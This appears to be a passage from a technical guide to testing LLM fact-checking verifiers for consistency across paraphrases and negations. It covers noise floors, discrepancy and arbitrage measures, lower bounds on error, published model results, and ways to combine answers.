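Suppose a tester asks the model each of four paraphrases ten times, and the shares of "true" answers are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The variance of these shares is 0.017. The average share is 65%, so sampling alone should produce a variance of about 0.65 × 0.35 / 10 = 0.023. The 30-point gap between the lowest and highest shares is therefore no larger than chance would produce with ten answers per paraphrase.

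Negating a claim changes its wording as well as its logic, so the resulting disagreement should exceed the disagreement between paraphrases, not just the noise floor. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes to medical prompts against both standards and found that some effects exceeded the noise floor but not the disagreement between paraphrases. Imel and Qi included a paraphrase control and found two to ten times more disagreement between complementary statements than between paraphrases. Li and colleagues had no such control. They acknowledge that answers to two wordings of the same negation differed by about as much as the error in the sum of Jev's answers to a statement and its negation, so part of their result may reflect sensitivity to wording in general.

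### Fixed or renewed evidence

If a verifier uses documents, the tester can give it the same documents for every version of the claim or let the system search again each time. When the documents stay the same, a conflict between verdicts must come from how the verifier handles the wording, apart from random variation. Searching again tests the whole system as a user would experience it, but a conflict may then come from the search.

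When each version gets its own evidence search, one search may find the decisive document while the other misses it. "True" and "not enough evidence" can then both be correct given the documents the verifier received, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. To find the cause, the tester can swap the documents, judging the original claim with those found for the negation and the negation with those found for the original. If each set of documents still leads to the same implied verdict on the original claim, the search caused the conflict.

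Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a biased search affects verdicts. They used a version of HerO, a fact-checking system that has a language model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim, then searches for documents that resemble it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims rated by fact-checking organisations. In separate runs, they prompted the model to write an imaginary fact-check that supported the claim, refuted it, or was balanced. The system always judged the original claim in the final step.

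The searches returned substantially different documents. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.42 between the supporting and refuting prompts to 0.56 between the refuting and balanced prompts. If the lists were equally long, 28% to 41% of each list was missing from the other, although Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each prompt.

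The verdicts changed much less in total. The supporting prompt raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 28.4% to 32.4% and lowered "refuted" from 66.8% to 62.8%. With the other two prompts, no share moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verifier may rely on a few key pieces of evidence, or that the different documents contain much the same information.

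These totals do not show how many individual verdicts changed. A four-point shift among 500 claims is a net change of 20 verdicts, which could mean that 20 moved to "supported", or that 60 moved there and 40 moved away. One claim in the paper, about hospice fraud, received "refuted" with the refuting and balanced prompts, "conflicting evidence" with the supporting prompt and "not enough evidence" with the unmodified system. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) counted individual changes in question answering and found that supplied documents reversed between 10.4% and 21.5% of answers, depending on the model. The stable totals are therefore weak evidence that a renewed search is harmless.

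Searching with the negation can also improve the evidence. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both the claim and a generated negation, merges the sentences it finds, and asks a language model to judge only the original claim. The system uses the negation to look for opposing evidence and never compares verdicts on the two versions. On AVeriTeC, adding the negated search raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of model and source, by at most 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell in the other three, which all involved Wikipedia, by at most 3.9 points.

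Neither of the two example negations printed in the paper actually negates the original claim. "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" becomes "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", and both could be true. "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" becomes "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing. These rewordings may still find useful documents as search queries, but using them as test versions would create false contradictions. Taken literally, the merging formula also discards any sentence that both searches returned, and those sentences may well be among the most relevant.

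A tester can combine the two approaches by searching once with the claim and once with an exact negation, then giving the verifier all the useful results from both searches with every version of the claim.

### Measures for verdicts

The following measures assume that the tester has already reversed the answers to any opposed framing.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | paraphrases whose verdict differs from the original's ÷ all paraphrases |
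| Pairwise agreement | pairs of paraphrases with the same verdict ÷ all pairs, counting the original as one of the wordings |
| Inconsistency rate | claims with at least one conflict between versions ÷ all claims |
| Both accepted | claim–negation pairs with "true" on both ÷ all claim–negation pairs |
| Both rejected | claim–negation pairs with "false" on both ÷ all claim–negation pairs |

Suppose a model checks a claim and four paraphrases of it, and one of the five verdicts differs from the rest. The flip rate is 25% if the differing verdict is for a paraphrase and 100% if it is for the original. Pairwise agreement is 60% either way, because six of the ten pairs match. The flip rate suits a system that will normally receive the original wording, while pairwise agreement is better if no wording has special status.

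The inconsistency rate rises with the number of versions. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of receiving the less common of two verdicts, 18% of claims will show a conflict with two wordings, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Inconsistency rates are therefore not comparable between studies that use different numbers of versions. The same applies to repeated runs. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, counts the share of claims that receive the same verdict in all three runs.

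For pairs of a claim and its negation, the tester should report separately the share where the verifier accepts both and the share where it rejects both, since their sum does not show whether the verifier tends to accept or reject. If the verifier can answer "not enough evidence", the tester should also report how often it does, because a verifier that always gives that answer would reduce both shares to zero.

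If the correct answers are available, the tester can separate harmful flips from helpful ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports the chance that a paraphrase turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, and the chance of the reverse. Suppose a verifier is right about 800 of 1,000 claims, and paraphrasing the claims makes 10% of the correct verdicts wrong and 40% of the incorrect ones right. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 80 verdicts have changed for the worse and 80 for the better. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also counts "repairs" and "damages" separately, along with the net difference, when comparing fact-checking procedures.

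Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define *paraphrastic consistency* as the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If *θ* is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, the measure is

*P*_C = average of [*θ*² + (1 − *θ*)²] = 1 − 2 × average of [*θ*(1 − *θ*)]

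Their example has three models, each 80% accurate. The first gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and wrong for the rest, so its *P*_C is 1 and none of its errors come from wording. The second gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem, so its *P*_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy. The third falls between them, as most real models do. Because the minimum depends on accuracy, a *P*_C of 0.70 would be poor for a model that is 80% accurate but fairly good for one that is 50% accurate, where the minimum is 0.50.

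Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness comes from paraphrasing. With accuracy *A*, the share is (1 − *P*_C) ÷ [2*A*(1 − *A*)]. At 80% accuracy and a *P*_C of 0.90, it is 0.10 ÷ 0.32, or about 31%. The remaining 69% comes from some problems being harder than others. Random variation between runs would count as an effect of paraphrasing, so the noise floor matters here too.

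When only "true" and "false" are allowed, two paraphrases are equally correct exactly when they receive the same verdict. *P*_C then equals pairwise agreement, so the tester can calculate it without knowing the right answers. With more labels, the two measures can differ, because two different wrong verdicts count as equally correct but don't agree. With few paraphrases, the tester should count distinct pairs instead of putting the observed share of correct verdicts into the formula, which also compares each paraphrase with itself. If four of five paraphrases are right, the formula gives 0.68, but only 60% of the distinct pairs match.

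### Measures for probabilities

If *p* is the probability given to the claim and *q* the probability given to its negation, the signed complement discrepancy is

*δ* = *p* + *q* − 1

*δ* is positive when the verifier's probabilities for the two statements add up to more than 1, and negative when they add up to less. The absolute discrepancy, |*δ*|, measures only the size of the discrepancy, not its direction. If a verifier gives 0.70 to the claim and 0.45 to its negation, *δ* and |*δ*| are both 0.15.

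*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* expresses the same conflict as a guaranteed betting profit. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where a trader earns ln(new price ÷ old price) for raising or lowering the price of a statement that turns out to be true. If the statement turns out to be false, the same formula applies to one minus each price. A trader facing inconsistent prices can move both to a consistent pair and profit whatever happens. The largest profit the trader can guarantee is

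*V* = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

For 0.70 and 0.45, the square roots are √0.385 = 0.620 and √0.135 = 0.367. They add up to 0.988, and −2 ln(0.988) is about 0.024. The trader earns this profit, whether the claim is true or false, by moving the claim's price to about 0.63 and the negation's to 0.37. When *p* and *q* add up to 1, so do the roots, and the profit is zero.

The paper counts a value of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so this pair fails. The threshold roughly corresponds to giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. It is a convention, chosen so that small fluctuations between runs don't count as failures. A verifier whose scores vary a lot between runs may need a higher threshold.

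The arbitrage measure gives a larger value to the same absolute discrepancy when probabilities are near 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have an absolute discrepancy of 0.10, but their arbitrage values are 0.010 and 0.057. This is appropriate if the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%. Rounding can also matter, because the value is infinite if a verifier gives exactly 1 to both statements. The tester should therefore limit probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 and report the limits.

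The next table applies these measures to four invented claims, taking anything above 0.5 as "true".

| Claim | *p* | *q* | *δ* | Arbitrage value | Verdicts on claim and negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.024 | true, false |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.35 | 0.134 | true, true |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.174 | false, false |
| D | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.030 | false, true |

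The average signed discrepancy is zero because the positive and negative errors cancel. The average absolute discrepancy is 0.25, and all four pairs fail the arbitrage check. Comparing labels alone would reveal only the conflicts on B and C.

The same cancellation happens with real claims. Imel and Qi asked Qwen3-4B about 48 AVeriTeC claims and their negations, in prompts that also contained the opinions of simulated peers. The signed discrepancy averaged 0.19 and the absolute discrepancy averaged 0.33. For the claims that fact-checkers had refuted, the signed average was only 0.02, which on its own would look like near-perfect consistency, but the absolute average was 0.29. A tester needs the signed average to detect a general lean and the absolute average to measure how far off individual pairs are.

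Random variation affects the two differently. In the signed average it tends to cancel, but in the absolute average every fluctuation counts as a discrepancy. Li and colleagues therefore estimate how large the absolute discrepancy would be for a consistent verifier with the same random variation. They ask each question twice and calculate, for each pair,

|(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*q*₁ − *q*₂)| ÷ √2

where the subscripts mark the two runs. The average over all pairs is the noise floor. Dividing by √2 corrects for the comparison of two noisy runs, where the discrepancy itself contains the noise of only one. If the claim receives 0.70 and then 0.66, and the negation 0.45 and then 0.47, the pair contributes 0.02 ÷ √2, or about 0.014. Jev's floor was 0.013 and its average absolute discrepancy 0.064, so random variation could not explain most of the latter.

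### Average answers and single draws

A tester who asks each version many times can calculate the absolute discrepancy in two ways. The first is to average the answers to each version, then measure how far the sum of the two averages is from 1. The second is to calculate the discrepancy for each pair of single answers, then average those discrepancies. Imel and Qi show that the first result can never exceed the second.

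In their example, a verifier answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, both to a claim and to its negation. Each average is 0.5, and the two add up to 1, so the discrepancy of the averages is zero. A single pair of answers adds up to 0.4 a quarter of the time, 1.0 half the time and 1.6 a quarter of the time, so the average discrepancy of single pairs is 0.3. This verifier has no lasting bias towards either wording, but a user who asks once about each will get conflicting answers half the time.

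The discrepancy of single draws is therefore the relevant measure for a system that asks each version once. The discrepancy of averages measures the conflict that would remain however many times each version was asked. In Imel and Qi's test of Llama-3.2-3B with evidence, the discrepancy was 0.184 for single draws and 0.168 for averages over 80 draws, so most of the conflict came from the wording. Qwen3-4B gave identical answers in all 80 draws of each request, so the two measures were equal.

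Estimating the discrepancy of averages takes many draws, because a small sample makes it look larger than it is. For the verifier that answers 0.2 or 0.8, the true value is zero, but the estimate would average about 0.15 with five draws per version and about 0.04 with 80. Comparisons of paraphrases have the same problem. Matta and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from how often 16 sampled answers agreed, and found an average difference of 0.163 between two paraphrases of the same question, which they attribute to the separate sampling for each prompt. If a model gives a particular answer half the time under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples will still differ by about 0.14 on average. Finding out how much of the 0.163 comes from the paraphrase would therefore require repeated samples of the same wording.

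## What measured inconsistency reveals about a verifier

If a verifier gives the same verdict, "true" or "false", to a claim and its exact negation, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. The tester can therefore count such pairs to find the minimum number of errors the verifier made.

The same reasoning applies to other logical relations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* gives the example of a forecasting model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team has to get through the group stage to win. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

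### How much error a rate proves

Suppose the verifier can answer only "true" or "false", and exactly one statement in each pair is true. Let *i* be the inconsistency rate, here the share of pairs that receive the same verdict on both statements, and let *w* be the share of pairs in which both verdicts are wrong. An inconsistent pair contains one error in two queries, and a pair with both verdicts wrong contains two, so

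error per query = *i*/2 + *w*

For example, if 20 of 100 pairs are inconsistent and the verifier is wrong on both sides of another 5, it makes 20 + 10 = 30 errors in 200 queries, or 15%. Without the correct answers, the tester sees only the 20 inconsistent pairs. The error rate must then be at least 10%, but it could be as high as 90% if the verifier were wrong on both sides of the other 80 pairs.

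| Verifier | Inconsistent pairs | Both verdicts wrong | Error per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "true" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin for each answer | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An inconsistency rate of zero therefore fits a perfect verifier and one that is wrong every time.

The formula also holds for two paraphrases, if *i* is the share of pairs that receive different verdicts. With more than two versions, the tester can count the verdicts in the minority. If four of five verdicts imply that the claim is true and one implies that it is false, at least one of the five is wrong. The minority's share, averaged over all claims, is the minimum error rate.

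If the verifier can also answer "not enough evidence", an inconsistent pair may contain two errors, as when the verifier answers "true" to both statements although the evidence settles neither. The exact formula then no longer holds, but the error is still at least *i*/2.

Faulty negations lower the minimum error rate. If 5 of the 20 inconsistent pairs may not be exact negations, only 15 prove an error, and the minimum falls from 10% to 7.5%. Sampling adds uncertainty when the tester generalizes to claims outside the test. Finding 20 inconsistent pairs in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true inconsistency rate of roughly 13% to 29%, which puts the minimum error rate between about 7% and 14%.

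The rate also depends on how the tester picks the cases. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 random positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a position makes no difference to the game, but it changed the engine's evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). An algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Similarly, a tester who selects claims because they look tricky will get a rate that does not describe everyday use.

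### Verifiers that have the answer in front of them

The formula applies directly to the results of Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. They took true facts from three knowledge graphs, databases that store facts in the form "Thomas Mann | award winner | Nobel Prize in Literature". For each true fact they made a false statement by replacing the last item, for example changing the capital of Vietnam from Hanoi to Sorkh Qaleh. Exactly one statement in each pair was therefore true, which an entity swap does not normally guarantee.

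The verifier also received about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of related database entries, chosen to include the true fact. On Freebase, one of the three databases, Meta's Llama2-13B was right about 90% of the statements and consistent on 81% of the pairs. Nearly all of its errors showed up as contradictions. Each inconsistent pair contains one wrong verdict, so the 19% of pairs that were inconsistent account for 9.5 points of the 10% error rate. That leaves 0.5% of pairs with both verdicts wrong, though the published figures are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 1.25%.

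The last column of the next table applies the same calculation to other models. Rounding could move each value by up to 0.75 points.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Consistency | Both verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, Freebase | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.5% |
| Llama2-7B, Freebase | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1% |
| Llama2-7B, NELL | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1% |
| Gemma-2B, Freebase | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1% |
| Llama2-70B, Freebase | 0.77 | 0.53 | about 0% |
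| GPT-4o, Freebase | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-2B, FEVER | 0.73 | 0.95 | 24.5% |

The shares in the first five rows are probably small largely because of the task. To get both verdicts wrong, a model would have to reject a statement printed in its prompt and also accept one missing from it. Real evidence rarely repeats a claim so exactly, and a verifier that misreads that evidence can easily get both the claim and its negation wrong.

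GPT-4o was only one point more accurate than Llama2-13B, but it contradicted itself less than half as often. About half of GPT-4o's errors came from pairs in which both verdicts were wrong. Someone who compared the two models by consistency alone would greatly overestimate the difference in their accuracy.

The FEVER result is a stronger warning. Ghosh and colleagues took 580 supported and 220 refuted claims written in ordinary English, negated each by hand, and supplied five retrieved claims as context. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was consistent on 95% of the pairs but wrong about 27% of the statements. A verifier that ignored the evidence, accepting every original claim and rejecting every negation, would be perfectly consistent and 72.5% accurate on these 800 claims (580 ÷ 800). Gemma's figures are close to that but do not prove that it behaved this way. If half of the claims had been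 false, such a verifier would have been 50% accurate and still perfectly consistent.

When the evidence was removed, Llama2-7B's consistency on Freebase fell from 0.77 to 0.03 and its accuracy from 0.88 to 0.51. Independent guesses would have been consistent about half the time, so the model must have been giving the same answer to nearly every claim and its negation. Llama2-13B called everything true on another test, which compared "not (A or B)" with "not A and not B". Because the two forms are equivalent, it scored 1.00 for consistency, although its accuracy was 0.25.

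Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on correct answers to true statements, false statements, and statements joined by "and" or "or". They reasoned that a model that is right about both a fact and its negation is also consistent. Averaged over all statement types, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. The training facts all came from Freebase, but the models also improved on data from other sources. On NELL, Llama2-7B's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.94 and its consistency from 0.44 to 0.88. By contrast, BERT's accuracy fell when Elazar and colleagues trained it only for agreement.

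Accuracy can also improve with little change in consistency. With fine-tuning, Gemma-2B's accuracy on FEVER rose from 0.73 to 0.95, while its consistency rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. The share of pairs with both verdicts wrong fell from 24.5% to about 3%, but a tester who tracked only contradictions would not have noticed.

Larger models may not need fine-tuning. Telling the model to answer "yes" only if the fact appeared in the context raised Llama2-70B's consistency from 0.53 to 0.99 and GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.98. The same instruction lowered Llama2-7B's consistency on NELL from 0.44 to 0.23. A measured consistency rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

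### Probabilities for real claims and their negations

Before collecting any model responses, Imel and Qi chose 48 AVeriTeC claims, of which fact-checkers had supported 24 and refuted 24. Qwen3-4B answered as a participant in a simulated discussion. Each prompt gave the participant's initial probability and those of four peers, who each said 0.2 or 0.8. When the prompt showed the negation, Imel and Qi subtracted all these probabilities from 1 so that both prompts carried the same information. They varied the initial position, the number of peers who disagreed with it, the order of the peers, whether evidence was present and whether the answer was private, which gave 7,680 responses.

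Qwen's average absolute discrepancy, 0.33, puts a lower bound on its error, much as the inconsistency rate does for labels. If the right probability for the claim is *x*, the right one for the negation is 1 − *x*, so the verifier's two errors must add up to at least |*δ*|. Qwen's probabilities were therefore off by at least 0.16 on average, whatever the right values were.

Supported and refuted claims gave very different results.

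| Claims | Mean signed discrepancy | Mean absolute discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.35 | 0.36 |
| Refuted | +0.02 | 0.29 |

Almost all the discrepancies were positive for supported claims, while positive and negative ones nearly cancelled for refuted claims. A general tendency to accept statements cannot explain this alone, since it would raise the sum of the claim's and negation's probabilities in both groups. But a model that sometimes overlooks "not" would give a true claim and its negation high probabilities, and a false claim and its negation low ones. Together, the two tendencies would both raise the sum for supported claims but offset each other for refuted ones.

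If each tendency were equally strong in both groups, the lean towards acceptance would contribute about 0.19 (the average of the two signed figures) and the neglect of "not" about 0.16 (half the difference between them). Imel and Qi do not make this calculation, and it describes only averages. The absolute discrepancy of 0.29 on refuted claims shows that individual claims differed widely. Some negations also changed the claim's tense or modality, which may have contributed.

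Imel and Qi found that complementary statements cause more disagreement than paraphrases, using 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes. In one, a sealed box contains a token that is either red or blue. They asked for the probability that the token is red and, separately, that it is blue, and reworded each statement without changing its meaning. The result held in all three small models they tested, with and without evidence.

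Trouble with the word "not" cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because neither "the token is red" nor "the token is blue" contains it. Replacing "is blue" with "is not red" increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B but reduced it for Gemma-3-4B. With the evidence visible, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up to exactly 1, which the averages don't show.

These results may not carry over to an ordinary verifier. The models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and every prompt contained other agents' opinions. Imel and Qi varied the number of these agents from two to eight and always found a positive average discrepancy, but they never tested the models without them. Switching to the other outcome, unlike paraphrasing, changed every probability in the prompt, so part of the gap between the two may come from how the models handle numbers. The paraphrase comparison also left out the 48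 real claims.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted. GPT-4.1's grade changed between wordings for 29.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and for 21.0% of those in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Its grade changed for 15.1% and 7.7% of the questions in the two mathematical benchmarks.

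Much of this inconsistency did not show up in overall accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and with the most common grade across paraphrases, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions. The scores matched because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

Some of the lowest inconsistency rates came from models that answered very few questions correctly. Qwen2.5 7B's grade changed on only 5.0% of the SimpleQA questions, but its accuracy was 0.4%. On a subset of SimpleQA, it declined to answer 97% of the questions. Among six sizes of Qwen3, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable on average, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated inconsistency.

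Logical rewording can be harder than paraphrasing. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and reworded each in four ways. One was the *contrapositive*, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The models could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

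| Model | Original question right | All five versions right | Negation | Double negation | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

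Gu and Chen call the second column of figures "family consistency", but it measures how often a model gets every version in a set right. A model that got all five versions wrong would be perfectly consistent and still fail. Long sets are also easy to fail. A model that was right 90.4% of the time, independently on each version, would get all five right in only 60.3% of sets. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of nearly 39 points is still striking, because by the same calculation its 98.9% accuracy on the original questions would give about 95% of sets fully right if the reworded versions were no harder.

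The last three columns need some caution. Gu and Chen define each as the share of sets in which a model answered both the original question and that column's reworded version correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score higher on negation than on the original questions, which is impossible under this definition. The broad pattern is probably sound, since GPT-5.4-mini did much worse on the contrapositive than on a change to the passive, where it scored 98.7%. Simple negation, the version most useful for fact-checking, caused relatively little trouble.

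More reasoning did not always help. With the reasoning setting on high, GPT-5.4-mini got all five versions right in 85.4% of the sets, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It answered "cannot be determined" to these questions 119 times out of 250, all of which were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The key may also be open to dispute, because in modern logic "all unicorns are white" does not imply that some unicorn is white. "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer if the questions ask for such inferences without stating that the things they describe exist.

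Models do much worse when a negated question requires them to find a different answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* tested eight models on open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models repeated the answer they had correctly given to the original question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%, so the failure is not confined to old or small models.

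We should not expect the same rates from a verifier, because it only has to reverse its verdict, whereas answering an open negated question requires rejecting the first answer and thinking of another. Gu and Chen's results suggest that reversing a verdict is much easier. On the open questions, though, models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This matters for verdicts too, because it means a model can contradict itself on a subject it knows well.

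Li and colleagues tested 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The pairs came from 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. One statement in each pair was that a particular label applied, and the other was that it did not. In 100 of the items, the labels were that a passage implied a sentence, contradicted it or did neither, which closely resembles fact-checking with a third verdict.

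| Verifier | Mean signed discrepancy | Mean absolute discrepancy | Pairs with both accepted or both rejected | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.054 | 0.064 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probability | −0.264 | 0.293 | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | +0.054 | 0.122 | 11.9% | 5.9% |

Each value in the last column is half the value before it and assumes that the verifier accepts a statement when it assigns that statement a probability above 0.5. Changing only how Qwen's probabilities are read multiplied the proven error by about 3.5 and reversed the direction of the average discrepancy, so neither rate measures only what the model knows.

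Because confident answers leave less room for a discrepancy, Li and colleagues also compared Jev and Qwen's next-word probabilities on pairs where the two gave similar answers to the first statement. Jev was still more consistent, but its probabilities for the three labels, which should add up to 1, added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its complement were almost perfectly consistent, so some recent models may pass this test easily, at least on some kinds of question.

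### Finding the cause of a high rate

The same inconsistency rate can come from different faults. The next table shows three invented verifiers, each tested on 50 true and 50 false claims and their negations. Apart from the fault described, they answer everything correctly.

| Fault | Contradictions on true claims | Contradictions on false claims | Inconsistency rate | Error per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
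| Accepts both statements for 20 claims (acquiescence) | 10 both accepted | 10 both accepted | 20% | 10% |
| Overlooks "not" for 20 claims | 10 both accepted | 10 both rejected | 20% | 10% |
| Guesses at random on 40 claims (ignorance) | 5 both accepted, 5 both rejected | 5 both accepted, 5 both rejected | 20% | 20% |

The verifier that guesses makes twice as many errors as the others, because its guesses are sometimes wrong on both versions of a claim. The faults also produce different patterns, so a small set of claims with known answers can help distinguish them. A tester without such a set can still change one feature of the test at a time and see whether the contradictions disappear.

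**Ambiguous claims.** The tester should rule out ambiguity first, because a contradiction on an ambiguous claim may not show an error. Someone who has not seen the verdicts should read each conflicting pair and look for a reading under which both verdicts hold. If there is one, the tester can state the intended meaning in both prompts and ask again. If the contradiction disappears, the ambiguity probably caused it. If it remains once the meaning is clear, one of the verdicts is wrong.

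Giving the verifier evidence that settles the claim tests whether its inconsistency comes from ignorance. Such evidence can raise consistency sharply, as it did for Llama2-7B, from 0.03 to 0.77. In Imel and Qi's invented situations, however, evidence that explicitly stated the outcome reduced the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but increased it for Gemma. Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain Gemma's contradictions when the evidence was visible.

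A second control is to allow the answer "not enough evidence", so that the verifier isn't forced to guess. The tester has to check that the verifier uses this answer properly. GPT-5.4 often answered "cannot be determined", which shows that a third option can create conflicts as well as remove them.

Jev's discrepancies were concentrated on items where its answer was uncertain, as one would expect if the difficulty of the items caused them. Qwen's next-word probabilities were no more consistent where the model was confident, which suggests a fault in how it handles the question.

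To check whether the verifier handles negation poorly, the tester replaces the negation with the remaining possibilities, such as "fell or stayed the same" for "did not rise". If the contradictions mostly disappear, "not" was the likely cause. Li and colleagues made a similar change by asking whether one of the other two labels applied. Qwen's next-word probabilities for these statements were also too low, so the word "not" was not the main problem. The new wording can be longer or harder to follow, so the tester can conclude little from a small change in the contradiction rate.

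**Acquiescence.** A verifier that tends to accept statements will accept both a claim and its negation, even when the negation contains no "not". Most of its contradictions will be pairs in which it accepts both statements, whether the original claim is true or false. A preference for the word "yes" could produce the same pattern, but the opposed framing distinguishes the two. When asked "Is it false that unemployment rose in 2024?", a verifier that accepts any statement will answer "no", meaning that unemployment did rise, while one that favours "yes" will answer "yes".

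Several faults can occur together and partly hide one another, as may have happened with the refuted AVeriTeC claims. A control may remove contradictions on some claims and add new ones on others, leaving the total unchanged. The tester should therefore apply each control to the individual pairs and count how many change.

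## Combining the answers into one verdict

The simplest rule is a majority vote. The tester reverses the verdicts on the negations, then reports the most common verdict, counting "not enough evidence" as a third option.

A vote ignores how sure the verifier was. If three paraphrases receive probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the vote is two to one for "true", but the average is 0.38, which means "false". An average uses more information, but one extreme answer can outweigh the others even if it is wrong. When a verifier returns only labels, the tester can ask about each wording several times and treat the share of "true" answers as a probability.

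Symmetrization extends the average to negations. If the claim has probability *p* and its negation has probability *q*, the combined probability of the claim is

*R* = (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2

If the claim's probability is 0.70 and the negation's is 0.45, *R* is 0.625. The claim's probability falls to 0.625 and the negation's falls to 0.375. Imel and Qi show that this is the smallest change that makes the two add up to 1.

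If there are several affirmative and several negated wordings, the tester should average the results for each group separately, then give the two averages equal weight so that the larger group does not dominate. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) builds this balance into its score. It takes the log-probability a language model assigns to a claim's words after a prompt for factual text, subtracts their log-probability after a prompt for non-factual text, and averages the difference over five differently worded pairs of prompts. Familiar names and common phrases make a claim's words more probable after either prompt, so their effect largely cancels.

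### Why negations do what more paraphrases cannot

Log-odds make the effect of acquiescence easy to calculate. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Let *t* be the log-odds that the verifier would give the claim if it had no lean towards accepting statements, and let *b* be the size of that lean. Then

log-odds of the claim = *t* + *b*

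log-odds of the negation = −*t* + *b*

Suppose *t* = −0.4, so that an unbiased verifier would give the claim a probability of 0.40 and call it false. If *b* = 1.0, the claim gets log-odds of 0.6 (a probability of 0.65) and the negation gets 1.4 (0.80), so the verifier accepts both. Half the difference between the log-odds is (0.6 − 1.4)/2 = −0.4, which equals *t* and gives the unbiased verdict, "false". Half their sum is 1.0, which equals *b*.

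Paraphrases cannot do this. Each one has log-odds of *t* + *b*, so each gets a probability of 0.65, and a hundred of them would all give the verdict "true". Negations help because acquiescence to a negation pushes the implied answer about the original claim towards "false". The same calculation works for a verifier that leans towards rejecting statements, in which case *b* is negative.

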